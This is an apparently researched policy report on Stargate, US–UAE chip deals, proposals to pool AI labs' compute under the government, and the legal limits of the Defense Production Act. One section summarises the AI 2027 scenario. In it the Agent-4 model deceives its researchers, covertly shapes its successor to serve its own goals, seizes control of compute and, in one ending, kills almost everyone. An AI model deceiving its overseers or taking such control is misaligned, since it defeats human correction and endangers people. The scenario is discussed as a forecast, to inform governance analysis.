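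The UAE best supports this argument. It agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to The Straits Times. But DW, citing a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, writes that the UAE had already cut all such ties in 2023, two years before the campus deal. If so, the deal did not cause the break, though it may have helped to keep the UAE away from China.

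The UAE is a much weaker example of democratic AI. OpenAI says that democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control, but its first partner under the program is a federation of hereditary monarchies where the official who oversees national security also controls the company building the data center. Keeping the UAE from aligning with China may still be worthwhile, but that reason for the project concerns alliances rather than democracy.

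Critics worry that someone could divert chips to China, that a Chinese company could rent time on them through an intermediary, or that spies could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run it elsewhere. Inspections and shipping records help with diversion but do little to prevent rentals or stolen weights, which call for different safeguards.

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the UAE committed to strict measures to prevent diversion, and the US and UAE governments agreed to strengthen identity checks on customers who use the compute. Cisco is to provide "zero-trust" security, which requires users and devices to prove their identity even inside the network. Having OpenAI and Oracle operate the cluster should also make it harder for a local company to secretly give outsiders access.

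None of these safeguards would stop the host government from applying pressure openly. The UAE could threaten to cut the site's power or demand more computing time for its own agencies. Doing so would risk its access to new American chips, and perhaps some of its investments in the United States, so it has good reasons not to. Those reasons would be weaker if relations with Washington had already broken down.

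Partner countries face a similar risk from the United States. A data center in Abu Dhabi depends on chips that the Commerce Department can withhold, even though OpenAI says the program helps governments build "sovereign AI capability". Keeping data inside the country protects its privacy, but the country still depends on American suppliers.

The July 2026 rule includes a promise to "favorably review" applications involving MGX to send chips and servers to the UAE, according to the CNBC report *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The fund had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to Trump's family, to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized the rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the possible risks to national security.

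That business relationship gives MGX's competitors and the public a reason to doubt the decision, but it does not prove that the investment influenced it. The administration had another plausible motive, since the Federal Register notice cites the UAE's help in the war against Iran and the rule also eases exports of military equipment. MGX also did not get everything it might have wanted. It still needs licences, while G42, for now, does not.

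Little is publicly known about how well the safeguards work. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to monitor sensitive goods, according to the Federal Register. But neither government is known to have published inspection results for the campus, a list of customers it has turned away or details of the identity checks. The rules on who may use the compute there will not be tested in practice until the first 200 MW opens.

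## How AGI scenarios depict government pooling of compute

American officials have helped Stargate get land, power and chips, but they have let each lab keep its own compute. In several AGI forecasts, the government goes further and brings competing labs' chips under one project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted this in June 2024 in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, gives the most detailed version.

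### What prompts the government to act in *AI 2027*

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an imaginary American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. It is useful for seeing what well-informed people expect officials to do, but it can't show that the officials' plan would work, because the plan's outcome is invented too.

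In February 2027, OpenBrain shows the government Agent-2, a model almost as good at hacking as the best human hackers. Somebody suggests nationalizing the company, and a staff memo sets out options from business as usual to full nationalization. Technology industry advisers object that a takeover would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so the president only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract. Chinese spies then steal the model, and the White House puts military and intelligence personnel on the company's security team.

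In *AI 2027*, AI systems are doing most of the work of AI research by August, and officials fear that a lead of a few months could decide a war. In case America's lead is threatened, the White House prepares a plan to use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to take data centers from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent.

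In October a whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. The public is furious, and officials worry that one private company is becoming too powerful. They amend OpenBrain's contract to create an Oversight Committee of executives and government representatives. They consider replacing the chief executive, but drop the idea when employees protest. The government now has a large say in what OpenBrain does, although every company still has its own chips.

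### The transfer of compute in the slowdown ending

The story splits into two endings when the committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 to reassess. Researchers find that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, so they shut it down and train a replacement, Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and DeepCent catches up.

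To protect the American lead, the president negotiates with the heads of the other companies, who want to keep some power and trust OpenBrain's safety record less than OpenBrain does. They agree to a form of "soft nationalization" in return for concessions, including a place in the project. In November 2027, the president invokes the Defense Production Act (DPA) to have the five companies closest behind OpenBrain sell it most of their compute, which all but ends their own work toward AGI.

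The table shows how this changes the shares of world AI compute in *AI 2027*. The figures for other countries are 100% minus the stated shares.

| Owner | Before the transfer | After the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, with a cloud partner | 20% | 50% |
| Other American owners | 50% | 20% |
| China | 10% | 10% |
| Other countries | 20% | 20% |

A fifth of the world's compute stays with other American owners because it is scattered among small clusters, used for critical work or too hard to secure. OpenBrain ends up with two and a half times its earlier compute and five times as much as DeepCent. But by February 2028, OpenBrain's AI speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold, so OpenBrain's research is only a third faster.

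A committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, takes control of the enlarged project. A few members have thought about taking over the world. As a precaution, the committee lets every member read the logs of the others' conversations with the AI.

### The race ending

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and OpenBrain makes a few quick fixes that don't work. The government never carries out its plan for the other companies' data centers. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and by mid-2028 Agent-5 fully controls OpenBrain's compute. Agent-5 makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI that replaces both of them kills almost everyone.

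In AI 2027, the vote to stop relying on Agent-4 decides whether people survive. Washington pools compute a month later, only in the ending where they do, and the extra compute makes up for time that OpenBrain loses after the vote. The scenario is therefore not a clear argument for pooling, and AI 2027 explicitly does not endorse many of the choices in either ending.

### China's single zone

China pools its compute more than a year before the United States does. In mid-2026, China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, much of it on older or smuggled chips. Its leader begins to nationalize AI research, first by making companies share information. Over the next year, the best researchers form a collective led by DeepCent and share their algorithms, data and compute.

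The Chinese government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at Tianwan, the world's largest nuclear power plant, for a new data center and secure housing. At first the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80 percent of new chips go to the zone. The zone holds 40 percent of the country's AI compute by February 2027 and 60 percent by August, when it has the equivalent of 5 million H100 chips and draws 4 GW.

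Another 15 percent serves DeepCent at other sites, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*. That brings the total to 75 percent, somewhat less than the "almost all" in the main text.

Pooling does not give China more chips, and its share of world compute falls to 10 percent over the same period. The zone does help with security, because its outside connections have been cut and US cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2 therefore do no serious immediate damage. China's leader can order all this without having to bargain with chief executives, as the American president must.

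### The Project in *Situational Awareness*

Aschenbrenner's scenario is less detailed. He mainly argues that by 2027 or 2028 the United States will have some form of government AGI project, which he calls "The Project". He finds it "an insane proposition" that the government would let a start-up develop superintelligence (AI much smarter than people).

He expects officials to act late and then very quickly, as they did with Covid. In early March 2020 many still dismissed the disease, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. With AI, he expects a consensus to form as models begin to automate office work, followed by a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon or hacks a critical system. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading labs could also trigger government action.

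The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, also started slowly. Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941.

Situational Awareness suggests that the Project could be a joint venture between the major cloud companies, the AI labs and the government, without literal nationalization. The arrangement might use defense contracts like those of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are Aschenbrenner's), much as they made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He also wants the Senate to confirm key officials, because Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project.

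Like the project Aschenbrenner describes, Stargate LLC was a joint venture, formed by a lab, a cloud company and investors, but the government was not a partner in it. Aschenbrenner would combine Western AI efforts and "use every GPU we can find", whereas OpenAI's rivals kept their own chips when Stargate began.

*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, accepts that investment on this scale could produce AGI and that AGI would be essential to military competition, but disputes that a government takeover follows. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing supports this objection, because Boeing built bombers for the military and remained a private company with competitors. The government can therefore control how a weapon is used without merging the firms that make it.

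### Revisions and newer scenarios

Both forecasts are still open. A 2026 review of Aschenbrenner's predictions, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, found growing national security involvement but no Project, though the deadline has not yet passed.

The revisions to *AI 2027* have mostly concerned its dates. A July 2025 update pushed back the median forecast for an AI that can do all of a lab's coding by a year and a half, but kept 2027 as a serious possibility. A note that November added that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI when the scenario was published, and that the median forecasts had been somewhat later. Neither note changes how the transfer of compute works.

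*AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander writes in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that he expects governments to treat AI companies like uranium miners, as private businesses to be watched closely for security reasons. He does not predict complete nationalization.

In *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, the president directs compute away from OpenBrain. China invades Taiwan, and engineers there destroy the factory of TSMC, the world's largest chipmaker, to keep it out of Chinese hands. Chips become extremely scarce, so the president limits the percentage that OpenBrain may use for itself so that other essential services have enough. The government directs compute here without pooling it, and a severe shortage is a believable reason for doing so.

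### How much compute a national project could gather

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated for Epoch AI what such a program could achieve. They assumed that the government would start it, that private companies' compute would come under it, and that spending would reach a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or the Apollo moon program's at its peak. They also assumed ample political support, so they studied only physical limits.

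At its peak, Apollo took about 0.8 percent of GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho suppose that the project spends this much for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware, and that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year. If the project trained one model for 100 days, with the chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed, it would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A separate estimate based on Nvidia's sales gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

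Their main figure is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4 and two years ahead of the existing trend. Merging the labs' resources accounts for only part of this gain. It would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, or about one year of normal growth. The increase in *AI 2027* is smaller, at two and a half times, partly because some American compute stays out of the pool.

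Berg and Ho conclude that electricity would not be the main obstacle, but their estimate of 7.4 GW looks too low. They assume 40 percent utilization and seem to have reduced the chips' power draw in the same proportion. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 GW. Based on Epoch AI's later estimates for Stargate, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 22 GW of IT power at Abilene's ratio of computing to power, and still about 9 GW at the ratio forecast for Milam County.

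The paper lists other weaknesses. A war over Taiwan might both prompt a national project and cut off its chip supply. Buying on this scale would raise prices. Labs also need time for experiments and trial runs before a very large training run, and more money would not remove that delay.

*AI 2027* implies an even larger pool. If 5 million H100-equivalents are 60 percent of China's compute and China has a tenth of the world's, then OpenBrain's half of the world's compute is over 40 million. But another footnote in *AI 2027* puts the project at 100 million in September 2027, before the transfer, so the scenario's percentages are more reliable than its absolute numbers.

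### What the Defense Production Act permits

The Defense Production Act (DPA) gives the president several separate powers. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the law against Anthropic. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, then wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the best-established power is the priority order, which requires a company to fill the government's order before its other orders. The government uses this power regularly, including for software.

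The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used the allocation power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. Rozenshtein, citing the former military appeals judge James Baker, notes that the government has barely used this power since. Nobody knows, therefore, how broadly courts would let the government use it.

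Other parts of the law let the government offer loans, subsidies and promises to buy products to expand production. On October 22, 2026, Trump authorized federal purchasing and financial tools for petroleum capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026). The administration expected the money to increase refining and lower fuel prices, but experts were skeptical, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that DPA money was also going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York.

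Rozenshtein says the law's latest extension ends in September 2026, so the extension appears to cover at least the law's financial powers. The government could use those powers to help pay for new data centers or power plants, but not to move existing chips from one lab to another.

The DPA also allows voluntary agreements, in which companies cooperate for national defense under government supervision and get a legal defense against antitrust suits for what they do under the agreement. Competing labs could use one to plan a shared training run or divide up scarce chips, which antitrust law might otherwise treat as collusion.

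### Whether it could force a sale or a merger

If the president wanted Google's compute to go to OpenAI, a priority order could put a government project ahead of other customers for computing time in Google's cloud. If the Pentagon hired OpenAI to do the work, OpenAI would pass that priority on to its suppliers. In either case, Google would get paid and keep its chips.

The allocation power comes closer to pooling because it covers facilities, which include data centers. The president might order several companies to reserve most of their capacity for one project. The law's wording is broad enough for government lawyers to defend such an order. The companies would argue that Congress never clearly authorized it, and the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. The Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs partly for that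 reason.

A forced sale is harder to justify. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026) points out that the DPA does not typically permit the government to seize companies. The original 1950 act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Berg and Ho therefore probably overstate the DPA's reach when they write that a national project could use it to requisition power plants. The law also does not give the president the power to order companies to merge.

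A government that lawfully took over the buildings and chips might still fail to keep the researchers. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard raises the problem of tacit knowledge, or know-how that people have never written down. Staff who objected could resign, and in *AI 2027* employee protests save the chief executive's job.

A court challenge could also delay the transfer of chips. Rozenshtein expects that a company would comply under protest, because refusal is a crime, and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days. If this delayed the transfer for a month, a lab whose AI sped up research 20-fold would make 20 months' worth of algorithmic progress at the ordinary pace before receiving the extra chips.

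*AI 2027* seems to take all this into account. According to a footnote, the transfer would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the chief executives resisted. In the scenario, it succeeds because they don't sue and accept token payments. The transfer depends mostly on their consent, and the Defense Production Act mainly makes it easier to carry out what they have agreed.

A legal threat might help produce that consent. Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage" in some cases. A chief executive who doubted that a judge would block an allocation order might prefer a seat on the committee to a lawsuit. The scenario's bargain is therefore plausible, but five companies would have to accept it at about the same time. A company that refused and sued could keep its compute out of the project while its case lasted.

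### The case for a single project

Supporters' first argument for a government-led project is security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) considers it almost certain that Chinese spies have penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could ever protect its models against a determined state. Doing so would require strict vetting, constant monitoring and physical defenses for data centers, some of which he thinks only the government can provide.

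In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a paper for the research group Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) acknowledge that a single project would also give spies fewer targets. But in the discussion that followed the paper, one participant expected that the government could protect two to five projects against foreign intelligence services. It is also unclear whether a merged project would employ fewer people who could leak its secrets.

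In *AI 2027*, the government catches the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain in August, three months before it moves any compute. The security argument for government protection of the labs is strong, but the security argument for merging them is much weaker.

Another argument is that a large lead gives a project time to be careful. If it is six months ahead, it can delay a training run for three months to investigate a warning sign and still be in front. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead, and he thinks competing labs would have trouble agreeing to do it together.

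A lead gives time for caution, but someone still has to choose it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain pulls ahead again after the transfer, and its AI presents several strategies to the president. One is a compromise with China that would give both countries more time. The president instead chooses the strategy called "We win, they lose", and the race continues.

Pooling would also reduce the number of competing labs. A lab that fears its competitors will skip safety tests is under pressure to skip them too, and a merger would remove that pressure among Western labs. Some readers of Hadshar and Davidson's paper also argued that every additional project adds to the risk that somebody builds an AI with dangerous goals. If each of five projects independently had a 10 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one did would be 41 percent.

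That calculation exaggerates the difference. Labs use similar methods and learn from one another's mistakes, so their risks are not independent. A merged project would also train many models, probably with more compute than any of the separate labs had.

### The case against

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. While several labs have comparable AI, someone who tried to seize control with one lab's models would face opponents with similar tools, but the leaders of a single project would have no such rival at home. The committee in *AI 2027* does protect the 2028 election, but partly because its members fear that somebody would expose them if they didn't.

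Aschenbrenner also worries about concentrated power but reaches the opposite conclusion. He fears that the head of a private lab could use superintelligence to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, elections and military officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the state for centuries, whereas special governance structures at AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested".

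The disagreement depends largely on whether those public checks would work on a secret project that moved very quickly. Courts can't stop abuses they don't know about, and the Manhattan Project shows that the government can hide a very large program from Congress. Senate confirmation of the project's leaders would help, but senators would have to judge the appointees before knowing what powers the AI would give them.

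Pooling compute in one project also increases the harm that sabotage or a mistake can do. In *AI 2027*, concentration gives DeepCent better security sooner, but the company has to work more cautiously because successful sabotage would do more damage. American attacks, and the precautions against them, slow it down by about 25 percent and later by 40 percent. The transfer of compute to OpenBrain effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five trailing companies, so none of them would be working on a safer design if OpenBrain's researchers missed a flaw in their own AI.

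Pooling could also alarm other countries. After the transfer in the slowdown ending, China fears that the American lead will become insurmountable and considers going to war. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether pooling would ease the race by widening the lead or push China to speed up. China is also desperate for an agreement in the race ending, where the United States pools nothing, so its fear may come mainly from American progress, regardless of how many labs are behind it.

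A single project might not be faster. More compute would help, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel out the gain. Some of the paper's readers thought centralization would slow progress greatly and considered this its most important effect. Anyone who wants more time for safety research might welcome a slowdown, but it would defeat the purpose for officials who had merged the labs to stay ahead of China.

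The paper, which Forethought published as a rough research note, presents its conclusion as very uncertain. It favors improving the safeguards for either outcome over making a single project more likely.

Several governments could also share control of a project. Aschenbrenner wants a coalition of democracies, modeled on the secret wartime pact in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on nuclear weapons. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines such a collaboration in more detail, though most of it is unfinished work that the group does not plan to continue. Partner governments could restrain an American president where a purely national committee might not, but they would first have to agree on who could use the compute.

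## Presidential endorsement and government pooling compared

Trump backed one lab's data centers in January 2025 without taking compute from its competitors. When a government pools compute in *AI 2027* or *Situational Awareness*, competing labs give up their chips or merge into a single project. The table compares those imagined projects with Stargate's American sites.

| Question | Stargate | Government pooling |
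|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | Oracle, SoftBank or another private company | The leading lab and its cloud partner, or a venture that includes the government |
| Who decides what they run? | OpenAI | A committee or project that includes officials |
| What happens to rival labs? | They keep their compute and add more | They lose most of their compute or join the project |
| What legal authority does the government use? | Its ordinary powers over permits, land and tariffs | The Defense Production Act (DPA) or a new law, plus the companies' consent |
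| Who bears the cost? | Shareholders, lenders and suppliers | Taxpayers, and the shareholders of labs that are underpaid for their chips |
| What security and safety duties apply? | No published federal duties specific to the sites | Vetting, government security staff and official oversight of models |

### Chips, rivals and duties

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If the two merged, they would combine their rental contracts, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle would still own most of the machines. A government that wanted to pool compute would therefore have to bargain with or give orders to the cloud companies as well as the labs. Epoch AI estimates that those four companies and Meta owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

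A large amount of compute has already moved from one lab to a rival without a government order. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data center belonging to Elon Musk's xAI (now called SpaceXAI), along with part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100-equivalents and the price of the whole deal at up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 held roughly half of the compute that Musk's lab had at the end of 2025.

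Musk's company collects high rent and keeps its machines, whereas the trailing labs in *AI 2027* accept nominal payments. A lab that has fallen behind may therefore give up compute willingly if paid enough, which would make pooling easier but much more expensive than in the scenario.

Security duties also differ greatly. No published federal rule requires Stargate sites in the United States to do anything like the model testing in Biden's revoked order. But the Abu Dhabi campus has rules on who may use its chips, so the published federal controls are stricter there than in Texas.

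### Endorsement, facilitation or direction

| Part of Stargate | Level of government involvement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 announcement | Endorsement | Trump gave his support and promised help, but no money or contract |
| Ratepayer Protection Pledge | Endorsement | Seven companies made voluntary promises at the White House |
| Energy and permitting orders | Facilitation | They speed up federal decisions for any project that qualifies |
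| Chip tariff exemption | Facilitation | It spares all American data centers a cost |
| Ohio campus | Facilitation | The government supplies land and steers Japanese money to the power plants |
| Abu Dhabi campus | Facilitation with some direction | Officials decide which companies may receive and use the chips |
| Leases with Oracle and SoftBank | None | The companies negotiated them among themselves |

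The government's involvement has grown since the announcement, from a speech in 2025 to a land lease in 2026, but nearly all of the growth has been in helping the project proceed. Even in Abu Dhabi, where officials have the most say, OpenAI chooses which models to train and run.

### Building a bigger share and taking one

A lab can gain a larger share of the world's compute by building faster than everyone else or by taking over chips that others already have. Suppose the leading lab starts with a share s. Over some period its compute grows by a multiple gL, while everyone else's grows by a multiple gR. Its new share is:

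s·gL / (s·gL + (1−s)·gR)

The top of the fraction is the leader's compute after the growth, and the bottom is the world's.

In *AI 2027*, the leader's share of compute rises from 20 to 50 percent. It starts with 20 units against 80 for everyone else, so to draw level by building alone, its compute would have to quadruple relative to theirs. If it triples its compute every year while the others grow 2.5-fold, it gains 20 percent on them annually. Its share is then 23 percent after one year and reaches half after about 7.6 years (1.2^7.6 ≈ 4). Pooling moves 30 units from the others to the leader at once and needs no new chips.

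The formula also shows why most federal help for data centers does little to concentrate compute. A measure that raises everyone's growth by the same proportion multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the leader's share stays the same. The tariff exemption works roughly this way. The Ohio campus is different because Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also asked about the electricity there, and they have to find elsewhere whatever OpenAI gets from that site.

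### OpenAI's share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's latest estimates of labs' compute use, published in September 2026, are for the end of 2025. The last column is based on the assumption that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating worldwide.

| Lab | Compute in H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
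| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

OpenAI probably had the most compute of the five, but DeepMind may have had more. The world total is also uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but only about 12 million were running if chips took six months to go into service instead of three. Epoch AI therefore puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent. This estimate excludes chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. Counting such arrangements differently could change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10 to 25 percent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

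OpenAI's share of the world's compute has been growing. Its compute increased about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If the world total triples while a lab with 11 percent of it quadruples its compute, everyone else's compute grows about 2.9-fold. At those rates, OpenAI would reach half the world's compute in roughly six and a half years, in 2032.

Neither rate is likely to last that long. Epoch AI notes that once the top labs use most of the world's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. Quadrupling it every year would then require spending on chips and data centers to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

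OpenAI's rivals are also growing quickly. Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year, faster than OpenAI's, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Some forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. Building data centers is therefore more likely to concentrate compute in two or three labs than in one.

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest cloud companies would make capital investments of $770 billion that year and over $1 trillion in 2027. Comparing the 2026 figures overstates OpenAI's disadvantage, because OpenAI pays one year's rent on machines that last several years, and some of the $770 billion goes toward building data centers for OpenAI.

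Google could also catch up by giving DeepMind more of its own chips. It owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but DeepMind probably used less than half of those in operation. The rest served cloud customers and other Google products, such as video recommendation systems. Reassigning chips could give DeepMind more compute than OpenAI had, though Google would lose cloud revenue.

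If the world's stock of AI computing power tripled again in 2026, to about 60 million H100-equivalents, the Abilene campus would hold less than 2 percent of it with all eight buildings running.

If the government had pooled the five labs' compute at the end of 2025, the combined project would have had 6.1 million H100-equivalents. That is 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone had, somewhat less than the four- to fivefold gain Berg and Ho expected from consolidation. The project would have held only about 38 percent of the world's operating compute. To reach the 50 percent in *AI 2027*, officials would probably have had to take chips from other cloud customers too, and those customers would not have received a place in the project as compensation.

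### Whether Stargate is a Manhattan Project

Officials have often compared AI with the Manhattan Project, but the comparison fits Stargate poorly. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, the month after the Stargate announcement (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*), but he was describing the race as a whole.

Stargate does not meet two of Berg and Ho's three conditions for an AI Manhattan Project, because OpenAI and its partners, not the government, started it, and rival labs contributed no chips.

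Stargate's planned spending is on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Its $500 billion over four years is $125 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of GDP. The Manhattan Project cost the same share at its peak, equal to about $122 billion today. Stargate's actual spending has been much slower. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the biggest American technology companies' spending at some $670 billion in 2026. That is about 2 percent of GDP and more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak annual cost, so size alone can't distinguish a state project from an ordinary investment boom.

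Private contractors, including DuPont and Chrysler, also worked on the Manhattan Project. A South China Morning Post commentary on a later federal program, the Genesis Mission, argues that state ownership defined the Manhattan Project and that America has since gone from "a sovereign owner to a mere tenant". At the Ohio campus, the government is the landlord, but it has less claim to the computers than a tenant would.

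Stargate also has different customers from the Manhattan Project, which made a weapon for one government. OpenAI used roughly half of its compute in 2025 to run its products, which have around a billion users. A president who took over the Stargate sites for research would have to cut off many of those users or find other chips to serve them.

Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison is useful in one respect, as a warning about letting one person make enormous decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others might use to cause great harm. Stargate gives more compute to a company whose chief executive makes such decisions, whereas in the Manhattan Project the state made the decision.

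### Whether it was mainly publicity

Skeptics can make a good case that Stargate was mainly publicity. The company announced at the White House had no staff a year later, the Abilene site was already under construction before the announcement, and the government contributed no money. Lenders also turned OpenAI down when it later tried to build its own data centers, which suggests that the president's support had not reassured them.

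This criticism is right about the announcement and Stargate LLC but wrong about the wider program. Most of the Abilene site is running, and builders are working on six more American sites. The president's role in those sites was mostly symbolic, because the companies could probably have built them without him. His administration had a real effect in Abu Dhabi, where the project needed its permission for the chips. It will also have one in Ohio if it delivers the power plants.

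### Federal steps toward control of the labs

Since late 2025, the government has taken several steps toward directing AI companies that are largely unrelated to Stargate. Most of these steps affect how labs behave rather than who has the compute.

| Step | Effect on who has compute | Effect on how labs behave |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, from November 2025 | Small: companies donate some computing time | Little |
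| DPA threat against Anthropic, February 2026 | None | The military demanded use of its models without the company's restrictions |
| Export controls and vetting of models, from June 2026 | None | Officials influenced when and to whom labs released models |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Voluntary audits and internal controls |
| Frontier AI bills | None in their main provisions | Evaluations and power to block models, if Congress passes them |

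#### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission comes closest to government pooling of compute. Trump established it by executive order on November 24, 2025, to speed up scientific research with AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The document directs the Energy Secretary to build a shared platform from the national laboratories' supercomputers, cloud services and resources available through industry partners.

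The order gives the secretary no power to take a private company's chips. Partners join through agreements, and all spending depends on Congress. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted that the order had no defined budget, though a real Manhattan Project would be expected to have one.

Competing companies have nevertheless contributed to the same federal program, the Genesis Mission. In October 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported $2.4 billion in contributions from donors including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and AMD. The following month, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) put the total at $2.5 billion. It also listed 297 research projects at 369 institutions and a new supercomputer called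 Lux.

The donated tools and computing are worth about 5 percent of what OpenAI alone planned to spend on compute in 2026. Compute credits also give researchers temporary use of machines that the companies keep. The program gives scientists more compute without taking a noticeable amount from any lab.

#### The threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to grant the military unfettered access to the company's AI model. Otherwise, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it adapt the model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Rozenshtein explains that Anthropic would not allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

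Hegseth was trying to direct a lab, not to pool compute. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that officials threatened to use Anthropic's software without its agreement. They did not ask for its chips or propose to give its contracts with Amazon or Google to another lab. The government is not known to have carried out the DPA threat, and has instead fought Anthropic in court over the supply-chain designation.

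The episode does make the scenarios more believable in one way. An official threatened a frontier lab with the DPA over contract terms, in peacetime and with only a few days' notice. A president who believed a war depended on AI would have a much stronger motive.

#### Control over releases

In June 2026, the government began to influence which models the public could use. Trump signed an order on June 2 that let federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release, though participation was voluntary, according to Newsday. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes this order and a later national security memorandum as a turn to a "custodial stance".

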